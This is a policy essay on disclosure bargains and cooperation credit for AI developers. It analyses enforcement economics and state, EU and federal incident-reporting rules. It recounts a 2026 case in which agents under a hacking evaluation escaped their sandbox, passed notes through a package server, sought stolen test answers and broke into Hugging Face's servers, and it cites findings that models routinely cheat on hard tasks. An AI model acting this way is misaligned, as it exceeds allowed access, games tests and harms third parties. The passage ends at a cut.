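# Could credit for cooperation induce AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour?

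## What would a disclosure bargain for AI developers be?

Prosecutors and regulators in many fields punish a company less, or not at all, if it reports its own wrongdoing and helps them deal with it. Lawyers call this leniency cooperation credit. A disclosure bargain would extend the idea to artificial intelligence. A developer that found dangerous behaviour in one of its models would report it and get defined legal protection in return. Dangerous behaviour means conduct or a capability that could cause serious harm, such as escaping from a test environment, deceiving the developer or enabling an attack. The idea matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, because they are the first to see what those models do and sometimes the only ones who ever see it.

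### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from pursuing risky hacking, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only link to the outside was Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages.

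*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a fuller account, which starts two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) left a note in Artifactory for other agents. On 26 May an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that agents had been using Artifactory as a message board. Their staff blocked one escape route and rebuilt Artifactory, and the hacking tests resumed.

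By 8 July the agents had found new ways out. Some of them, stuck on ExploitGym tasks, looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. A day later they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines, though none of this improved their test scores.

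Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded actions, listed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials among the material accessed, and said the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. On 21 July, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly identified its own models as the source.

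### How cooperation credit works

Cooperation credit presupposes a violation and a sanction for it. The authority reduces the sanction if the company comes forward and meets certain conditions. The US Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy is a clear example. The department announced it on 10 March 2026 as its first policy of this kind for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which has had a separate leniency programme since the early 1990s. The policy still applies. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* describes an autumn memo telling prosecutors in a new division to follow the department's broader corporate policies.

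The main condition is self-disclosure, which means telling an authority about a matter before the authority learns of it another way. The company must also cooperate fully with the investigation and repair what went wrong. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) sets out what a company gets in return:

| What the company did | How the case ends | Effect on the fine |
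| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported in time, cooperated and repaired, with no aggravating circumstances | Prosecutors decline to prosecute | No criminal fine |
| Reported, but missed a requirement or had aggravating circumstances, such as a recent conviction | A non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no outside monitor | 50% to 75% off the low end of the guideline range |
| Any other case | Prosecutors choose | At most 50% off |

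In the middle row, a company facing a guideline range that starts at $40 million would pay $10 million to $20 million. The law firm Steptoe notes that prosecutors keep full discretion over whether a company has met the conditions, so even the top row is not guaranteed. But the department first declined to prosecute under the policy almost immediately, in a foreign bribery case involving the French medical device company Balt.

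The National Law Review explains that a company must come forward reasonably promptly, before the department knows of the misconduct and before it is about to come out anyway. The company must also have had no existing obligation to report, and telling only a regulator generally does not count. Suppose the Hugging Face breach was a crime. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, which looks prompt. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, though without identifying a culprit, and a public statement is not by itself a disclosure to the department's criminal prosecutors. OpenAI could argue for credit, but a prosecutor could reasonably refuse it.

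### A discount needs a penalty

The harder problem is that the breach may not have been a crime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a person who did what the agents did would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute. But nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to do it, and liability under the statute depends on human intent. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

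Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, make the case for liability. One provision of the statute covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless when it set a highly capable model to exploit software while its safeguards were off and it had a link to the outside. They cite a 1991 appeals decision upholding the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. They also point to a June 2026 executive order that tells the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases involving AI.

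The provision's wording weakens this argument. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, and OpenAI had built the sandbox to prevent access. The man in the 1991 case, by contrast, released his program on purpose. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, since the company would have to have been at least reckless. His view seems more likely to be right under present law, though it is untested.

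A breach of another company's servers may not be an offence, and most of what developers find in testing is even less likely to be one. The analogy with corporate crime starts to fail here, because a developer that faces no penalty gains nothing from a 75% reduction, and a company that no prosecutor could charge gains little from a promise not to prosecute.

### What a developer might have to report

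How much of the analogy holds depends on the case. Sometimes a developer will have broken the law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that conceals known security weaknesses while advertising its safeguards may be deceiving consumers, and that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it for that. Ordinary cooperation credit fits such a case well enough, because there is a violation and an agency that can punish it less severely if the company comes forward.

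In other cases a model has harmed someone, whether or not anyone committed an offence, and the developer's exposure is mostly civil. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect lawsuits to rest mainly on negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Plaintiffs could include the company whose systems the model entered, that company's customers if their data leaked, and shareholders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, but the next victim might. A prosecutor's leniency would not protect the developer from such a suit.

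The remaining possibility is that a model does something alarming in a test but, as far as anyone knows, harms nobody outside the company. The activity that OpenAI's team noticed in late May is an example. About six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents were passing notes through a channel that should not have existed and reaching the internet when they should have had no access to it. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company in that position may have no clear duty to disclose if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or applicable industry-specific rule.

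The test finding is probably the most valuable of these for public safety, because there is still time to act on it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. An outside authority that had heard of them in May might have asked why hacking tests were going ahead with a package server still attached, or it might have done nothing. We can't tell which from the account of those weeks. But cooperation credit in its usual form offers a developer the least when all it has to report is a test finding.

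### Duties and rewards

Lawmakers can require developers to report certain events and penalise those that do not, or they can reward reports that the law does not require. The Justice Department keeps the two approaches separate. It gives a company no credit for a disclosure it already had to make, because prosecutors see no reason to reward a company for meeting an obligation.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, favour a duty to report. They argue that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will draw more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. That is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on goodwill. However, a duty covers only the events that its drafters thought to describe. It is unclear, for instance, whether existing state laws covered the Hugging Face breach.

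Lawmakers can combine the two approaches and supply the missing sanction by punishing developers for hiding a model's behaviour but not for the behaviour itself. California already requires frontier developers to report certain incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under a rule like that, a developer whose agents escape a sandbox commits an offence only if it fails to report the escape by the deadline.

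Credit then has a place too, chiefly for developers that report late. A developer that missed the deadline, or whose managers learned late what an engineer had seen, could still come forward before the authority found out and pay a smaller fine. Without such a provision, a company that has been silent for a month has little reason to come forward. Lawmakers would have to include the provision deliberately, because copying the Justice Department's conditions might shut out developers that already had a duty to report, depending on the drafting. The department's 2025 criminal policy, whose conditions the current one largely carries over, excluded companies already obliged to disclose "to the Department of Justice". A duty to report to a state office would not obviously trigger that exclusion.

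### The four conditions

Whatever mix of duty and reward lawmakers choose, the bargain needs four things in place.

A disclosure bargain requires a real chance that concealment will be discovered. A company that expects never to be caught has no reason to fear a penalty for silence or to seek leniency. Steptoe treats the likelihood of detection as the most important factor in a company's decision to disclose, and contrasts US healthcare billing with foreign bribery. In healthcare billing, the government holds the claims data and insiders can earn a share of what it recovers, so silence is usually a mistake. Foreign bribery has historically been much harder to detect, and enforcement has relied heavily on companies reporting themselves. Dangerous model behaviour could be easy or hard to detect. The breach left traces on a victim's servers, and the victim was watching. But when models from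 Anthropic, another frontier developer, entered three organizations' systems during tests, two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. If the behaviour is found in the laboratory and never affects anyone outside it, there is no victim who could notice.

The authority that receives the report must be able to grant the leniency it offers. A federal prosecutor can decline a federal case but cannot bind a state attorney general or a committee of Congress. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has faced a Senate investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*) and a Delaware subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A developer's lawyers will put less trust in one office's promise the more other offices are free to ignore it.

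Developers also need a clear list of reportable events. In corporate crime, the criminal code provides one, since a company reports what the law forbids. Where there is no offence, somebody has to write the list. Models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation group METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such episode is reportable, the authority will receive more reports than it can handle, and if the standard is vague, a cautious lawyer will find that nothing quite meets it. A list would also help inside the company, because the people who saw the odd traffic in late May would have had a reason to report it to their managers.

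Finally, reports need some protection from use in lawsuits. A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer's own report that its agents had been slipping out of the sandbox would be excellent evidence of that. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the risk is real. It covers a suit over the breach, though OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A developer in that position would do better in court if it had written nothing down, so unprotected reports would discourage the disclosure that the bargain is meant to encourage.

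Lawmakers could offer developers use protection or immunity, which is much stronger. Use protection would keep a developer's report out of evidence but let plaintiffs prove the same facts from other sources. Immunity would free the developer from liability for the event, however anyone proved it. Under use protection, Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI using its own log of 17,000 actions as evidence, but immunity would have blocked the claim despite the log.

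## When would reporting cost a developer less than silence?

A developer that finds something alarming in one of its models can compare what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose, on average, by keeping quiet. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, mostly for polluters, price-fixers and dishonest employees. Their work explains how leniency can succeed without encouraging violations. It mostly leaves out the delay or loss of a product launch, which would be a major cost for an AI developer.

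### Why leniency need not weaken deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can reduce penalties for offenders who confess without encouraging more people to break the rules, as lower penalties might be expected to do. In their basic model, people decide whether to do something harmful, and the authority examines each person with probability p. Anyone it catches pays a penalty s, so people go ahead only if they gain at least the expected penalty, p × s. The authority then offers a lower penalty, r, to offenders who report themselves.

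An offender reports if r is no greater than p × s. If the authority sets r exactly equal to p × s, offenders come forward and face a guaranteed penalty equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. The expected penalty for the harmful act is unchanged, so the threat of punishment deters as many people as before.

Self-reporting lowers the cost of enforcement because the authority need not inspect companies that have already confessed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break a rule, and the authority inspects one company in ten and fines violators $1 million. Without self-reporting, it carries out 100 inspections. If it lets companies that report pay $100,000 instead, the 200 violators come forward, and it inspects a tenth of the remaining 800, which is 80. A company thinking of hiding a violation still faces the same one-in-ten risk of inspection. If companies dislike risk, self-reporting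 has a second benefit, since they would rather pay a certain $100,000 than face a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million.

The size of the saving depends on how the authority finds violations. Kaplow and Shavell note that when it already knows about an incident and is looking for the culprit, one confession ends the whole investigation. The Hugging Face breach fit this description for a few days in July, when the victim had a log of the attack but did not know whose model was responsible. Behaviour that nobody outside the developer has noticed is closer to the basic model, because an authority would have to examine developers one at a time.

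The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. It is 90% in the example and s × (1 − p) in general. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) makes the same complaint about the federal guidelines for sentencing companies. She calculates that if the government has a 20% chance of catching and punishing a company without a report, the penalty after reporting must be less than a fifth of the full one.

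The same arithmetic applies to the Justice Department's policy. The policy's middle tier offers a fine reduction of at most 75%, so reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is above 25%, assuming a company caught later would pay in full. If it could still get 50% off by cooperating once caught, the chance would have to be above 50%. The top tier avoids this problem because it involves no prosecution and no criminal fine. Arlen regards the department's readiness not to prosecute as a much stronger incentive than the guidelines.

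There is little evidence on whether discounts change behaviour. Arlen notes that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect in 1991 as before. This fits her view that the guidelines did little to improve detection and reporting, though other things could explain it. She also cites a study of companies that told the Securities and Exchange Commission they had restated their accounts, which found that those that reported themselves were significantly more likely to be punished.

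### Early repair

Reporting can also reduce the harm. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) considers violations that a company can clean up afterwards. Companies that report always clean up as much as is worth the cost, while those that keep quiet clean up only if an authority catches them. The government can also threaten silent companies with stiffer penalties at no cost to itself, which lets it deter the same number of violations with less enforcement effort.

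The first part of this fits AI only roughly, because a developer has its own reasons to fix an insecure sandbox. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package server in July without any authority telling them to, although the repair did not hold. But a developer that stays silent cannot prompt repairs elsewhere. Other developers running hacking tests with a similar package server would have had good reason to check it if they had known in late May what OpenAI's team knew.

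### The developer's choice

Kaplow and Shavell's offender loses nothing by reporting except the reduced penalty. A developer could lose more than that, so its choice needs extra terms. It does better by reporting when

**R + L + D < p × C**

The symbols stand for these amounts:

- R is the penalty the developer pays after reporting. Full credit makes it zero.
- L is the expected cost of lawsuits that the report causes, meaning suits that nobody would have brought if the developer had kept quiet.
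- D is the profit the developer loses because its report delays or stops a launch.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that an authority learns of the behaviour without a report.
- C is the total cost of being found out. It includes the penalty for hiding the behaviour, and any lawsuits and launch losses that follow discovery.

If L and D are zero and C is only a penalty, this reduces to Kaplow and Shavell's condition. Corporate lawyers already reason in much the same way. Steptoe advises companies to work out what disclosure would cost them after any leniency, and to compare that with what they would lose if the government investigated first, scaled down by the chance of being caught.

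### A worked example

The numbers here are assumptions, chosen to show how the terms interact. A developer finds dangerous behaviour shortly before a launch. Reporting it would delay the launch, which would cost the developer $100 million. The authority gives full credit, so a developer that reports pays no penalty.

| Assumed case | Cost of reporting | Cost of being found out | Detection probability above which reporting is cheaper |
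| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The penalty for hiding is $1 million | $100 million | $1 million | None |
| The penalty is $2 million a day for 180 days | $100 million | $360 million | About 28% |
| The same penalty, and the report brings $40 million in lawsuits | $140 million | $360 million | About 39% |
| The same penalty, no lawsuits, and discovery also costs the developer its launch | $100 million | $460 million | About 22% |

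With a $1 million penalty, the most that California's law allows for a single violation, the developer would rather hide the behaviour even if it were certain to be caught, since it would be paying $1 million to avoid losing $100 million. If discovery also meant bearing the launch loss, the detection probability would still have to be above 99% for reporting to cost less than silence.

The daily penalty changes the result because it grows while the developer stays silent. But if the authority found out within the first 50 days, the developer would owe at most $100 million, no more than it would have lost by reporting. A developer that expected to be caught quickly or not at all would have little reason to fear such a penalty, unless discovery also meant losing the launch.

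Lawsuits raise the threshold by 11 percentage points in the third case, so protection for reports could matter. Only suits caused by the report itself have this effect. If the same $40 million in claims would also follow discovery, they add to the cost of being discovered as well as the cost of reporting, and the threshold falls back to 35%. A developer whose model has broken into another company's servers may expect to be sued whether it reports the break-in or is found out. Lawsuits deter reporting more when the only evidence is in the developer's own files.

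The last case is the most favourable to reporting, because it assumes the developer would lose the launch whether it reported or was caught. That assumption is reasonable if discovery would come before release. If discovery came a year after release, the developer would already have had a year of sales and might be able to fix the model without withdrawing it. But a scandal could cost it far more than the original delay. The threshold therefore depends on when the developer expects to be caught.

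Investigations would add to these costs. According to Stanford Law School data cited by Steptoe, the average publicly disclosed foreign bribery investigation lasts about 39 months and costs the company about $62 million before any penalty. An inquiry into a model's behaviour might be much shorter, since most of the evidence would be logs held by one company. But if reporting led to an inquiry that expensive, and a silent developer faced one only if caught, the threshold would rise from 28% to about 38%.

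### What credit cannot repay

The developer in the example already gets full credit for reporting, so the authority has no penalty left to waive. Suppose the penalty for hiding is $360 million and the chance of detection is 20%. Silence then has an expected cost of $72 million, compared with $100 million for reporting. To close that gap through leniency alone, the authority would have to pay the developer $28 million.

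Kaplow and Shavell exclude such payments from their model. They acknowledge that rewards for telling the truth could improve on their result, but say these would be contrary to actual practice. A government that paid an AI company for admitting that its model was dangerous would have trouble defending the policy, and might get some admissions that weren't worth paying for. So credit can cancel a penalty but cannot realistically compensate a developer for a lost launch.

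The authority could instead raise the penalty for hiding. If discovery would again make the developer lose its launch, reporting is cheaper only when the penalty exceeds D × (1 − p) / p. When D is $100 million, that threshold is $400 million if the detection probability is 20%, $900 million if it is 10% and $1.9 billion if it is 5%. A large frontier developer might be able to pay even $1.9 billion, but legislators may hesitate to set a fine that high for failing to file a report. Doubling the detection probability from 5% to 10% would cut the required penalty by more than half, so better detection is a serious alternative to bigger fines.

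Whether to reduce the launch loss itself is harder to judge. An authority could make D smaller by promising to review reports quickly or to let a launch go ahead with extra safeguards. But if the model is dangerous, the public may need the delay. The promise makes most sense for behaviour that turns out to be minor or easy to fix, and a developer deciding whether to report will not always know if that is the case.

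A developer's decision to report depends on its own estimate of p, the probability of detection. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some offenders stay silent because they underestimate the risk, and others because they know from their circumstances that detection is unlikely. A developer knows who was present, which logs exist and whether the model interacted with anyone else's systems, but an authority has to set its terms without this information. If it sets them for an average p, the developers that stay silent will be those with the best-hidden findings.

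### Why cartels race to confess

Antitrust authorities can give companies a reason to confess even when those companies doubt the evidence would convict them. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up a market, and each member can testify against the others. Leniency programmes give relief from government penalties to the first member that cooperates. In *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, Harrington identifies two reasons to apply. A company may fear that the authority will convict it anyway (the prosecution effect) or that another member will apply first (the pre-emption effect).

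Fear that another cartel member will report first can prompt a company to report even when the threat of prosecution is weak. In Harrington's model, each member has private information about how likely the authority is to convict without a cooperating company. A member that thinks the case against it is weak can't be sure the others agree. If a more nervous member applies first, the rest lose their chance of relief and the applicant can testify against them.

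Landeo and Spier (2020), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, extend the idea beyond cartels to any group that causes harm together. They find that the strongest deterrent is a policy that gives larger discounts to members who report earlier. All the members then hurry to report, which Landeo and Spier call a race to the courthouse. *Ordered Leniency*, an experiment based on their earlier theoretical work, offers some support for this, since both mild and strong versions of the policy led participants to report promptly.

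A single developer is not in such a race, because it has no partner in the offence that could report first. If the only people who know about an escaped agent are employees who will stay quiet, the developer can wait for weeks and lose nothing. Only the prosecution effect gives it a reason to report, and that effect may be small for a hidden test finding.

Detection is more likely if somebody else knows about the behaviour. Let q be the chance that such a person comes forward when the authority would not have found out otherwise. The detection probability then rises from p to p + (1 − p) × q. With a 10% chance of ordinary detection and a 30% chance that an employee or an outside evaluator speaks up, the total is 37%. In the second case of the worked example, reporting costs less than silence at 37%, but 10% was far too low.

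OpenAI was under this kind of pressure by 20 July. The attack was already public, so anyone who traced the agents back to OpenAI could have named the company first. It identified itself the next day. Fear of being named first may have been the reason, but OpenAI also had a victim to warn. In late May, as far as is known, nobody outside the company had comparable evidence, so nobody could have forced it to disclose.

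Developers will race to report only if they also lose something by coming second. Under the Justice Department's rules, a company must report before the department learns of the misconduct to earn credit. A rule that gave the same credit whenever a developer came forward, even after an employee had already told the authority, would remove the reason to hurry. But Steptoe warns that the department's emphasis on speed, together with a 120-day whistleblower window it introduced in 2024, pushes companies to disclose before they know how far the problem extends. An AI developer might therefore report an odd log entry that has an innocent explanation, which is probably acceptable if early reports carry little risk.

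### The incentive not to look

So far this section has considered developers that already know about the behaviour, but a developer could also avoid the dilemma by not finding out. Arlen (1994) raised this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring employees deters some of them from offending, which reduces the company's liability, but it also uncovers crimes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the company is liable for those too. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

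Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which monitoring prevents two crimes but leaves the company worse off. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence. If the fine for an offence is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine does not help, because 1.5F is greater than F whatever F is.

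Arlen and Kraakman propose setting high penalties and reducing them for companies that monitor, investigate and report as they should. In the illustration, the fine for a company that monitors would have to be less than two-thirds of the fine for one that does not. They do not favour full immunity. A company that did everything right would still pay a substantial amount, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it takes account of the harm its business causes. This conflicts somewhat with the aim of inducing disclosure, because even a zero penalty may not offset a lost launch.

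The parallel with AI is imperfect. The employees in this argument offend less when they expect to be caught, but nobody should count on a model to do the same. Testing makes a model safer mainly because the developer learns what to fix. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analyse a closer case, in which a factory owner doesn't know what the factory is emitting and must investigate to correct the problem.

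During a costly review of its own brewery in Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although state officials would never have known about the emissions without Coors's investigation. Other companies could easily have concluded that such reviews were a mistake.

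Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary liability discourages investigation in two ways. A company that investigates is more likely to be caught for problems it finds that cost too much to fix. It also gains less from finding problems it can fix, because it probably wouldn't have been caught for them if it had stayed ignorant. They prefer to impose higher fines on companies that did not investigate. Since a regulator often can't observe how hard a company looked, they suggest judging this by things that are easier to see: how the regulator detected the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it.

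Duties to disclose can also discourage testing, even when there is no fine. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and suppress bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't distinguish a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test, so the penalty for silence is limited. If disclosure is compulsory, companies have to publish bad results too, so testing is worth less to them and they do less of it.

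In their model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes better use of the information companies have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more. But the benefit of voluntary disclosure comes from the additional favourable findings that reach buyers, which matter less to a safety authority that mainly wants the unfavourable ones. Voluntary testing could still help if developers fixed the problems they found without reporting them.

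Polinsky and Shavell's results also depend on who bears the harm. If companies had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful they had been, customers would have no reason to care about the risk, and the two disclosure rules would have the same effect. But lawsuits over a model's behaviour would probably rest on negligence, for which they find the same trade-off as with no liability. The victim also may not be a customer, who could punish the developer in advance by refusing to buy. Hugging Face, for example, was not buying the model that broke into its servers.

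### Could testing duties close the gap?

A bargain that persuades developers to report what they know could still leave them better off not knowing. Take the last case in the worked example, where the launch is worth $100 million, the penalty for hiding is $360 million and discovery also costs the launch. Assume a detection probability of 25%, just above the threshold, and a one-in-ten chance that a test will reveal dangerous behaviour. Leave aside the cost of the test and any lawsuits. Before running it, the developer faces these expected costs:

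| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, and reports anything dangerous | 10% × $100 million | $10 million |
| Tests, and hides anything dangerous | 10% × 25% × $460 million | $11.5 million |
| Does not test | 10% × 25% × $100 million | $2.5 million |

A developer that has run the test does better by reporting, as the bargain is designed to ensure. But it would do better still by not running the test. It could not owe a penalty for hiding a result it did not have, and it would save $7.5 million on average. The saving would be smaller if an undetected fault was likely to cause harm and bring lawsuits, and larger if an untested fault was less likely to be discovered.

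Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty covers only the results of risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. They argue that minimum requirements would reduce this problem. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a developer isn't put at a disadvantage for assessing risks carefully.

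A testing duty is easier to enforce than a reporting duty, because a missing test is much easier to detect than a hidden result. An authority can ask for the record of the test. If it would notice a skipped test nine times out of ten, a fine of about $8.4 million would cancel the $7.5 million saving in the example. The penalty for hiding a result would have to exceed $300 million to make the developer report what the test finds. Lawmakers would still need both duties, because a developer that had to test but had little to fear from hiding the results would not report them.

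Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should require them to disclose everything they learned. But they doubt that regulators know enough to control investigation that well. For example, the US rules they cite required bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

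AI tests are likely to have more gaps like this, because the behaviour is newer and changes with each model. OpenAI could have fully met a duty to run ExploitGym and still learned little about whether its models would leave the sandbox. The first warning, the note in the package server, came from a training run. A minimum duty would therefore have to require developers to monitor training and internal use as well as run a list of tests.

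Rules of that kind can penalise a developer that does no testing, but they are less effective against half-hearted testing. A developer could run the required test with too few attempts, or on a weaker version of the model, and truthfully report that it found nothing. Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposed approach might help here. If a victim or a rival's research later revealed dangerous behaviour, the authority could treat the developer's failure to find it as evidence of poor testing and increase the fine. The authority would have to allow for bad luck, since even thorough testing will miss things, and a developer that expected punishment for every miss might decide that thorough testing was not worth the money.

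## Which dangerous behaviour would a developer have to report?

A penalty for hiding a dangerous result works only if the law defines which results count. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted definitions for frontier developers, and two bills in the US House of Representatives would set a national definition. They differ mainly on whether someone must be harmed before a developer has to report.

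### The laws and the bills

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will follow at the start of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) lists all three as enacted. All three laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and, according to Arnold and Llerena, define the term identically.

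The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 adds detailed deadlines for these reports.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) in the US House of Representatives in June, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in July. Neither is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass before then. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes by their models.

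| Text | Events covered | Must there be harm? | Does internal deployment count? | Do near misses count? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, deception of the developer | Yes, except for deception | Yes | Only if they involve deception | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
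| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes under the Act | Unclear for models not yet released | No | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same four categories as the state laws | Only for the catastrophic-risk category | Yes | Not as such, but loss of control counts without harm | 72 hours |
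| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities | No | Yes | Yes, if luck and not the developer's safeguards prevented the harm | 7 days |

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

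### Why California did not count the breach

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out three of the four categories in the state laws, leaving only deception. Arnold and Llerena examined the elements of that category a few days after OpenAI identified its models as the source of the breach.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents certainly got around a control, since the sandbox existed to keep them off the internet. It is less clear whether they deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but that they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. The notes that agents left in the package server don't prove deception either,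 because the agents could have used a channel that nobody expected without trying to hide it.

The deception must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running a hacking test, but it gave the models set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met because, as far as they know, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

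They consider the last element the hardest. The behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and in their view a breach with limited damage falls far short of an event that kills dozens of people. A regulator could reply that the breach involved both an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, two of the routes to catastrophe that these laws address, and so showed the feared conduct on a small scale. But the regulator would still have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased, and nobody has an agreed way to measure that. A developer that decided not to report would have had a respectable legal argument.

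California also said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. This fits poorly with the law's own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which describe timely reporting as essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", because emerging risks haven't hurt many people yet.

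Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording doesn't require proof of deception, though a developer could still have disputed that the risk had increased.

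California may now change its definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August. On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told a state agency to advise on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, lists expanded incident reporting among the recommendations. These are proposals, and the existing definition stands until the legislature amends it.

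### The breach under EU law

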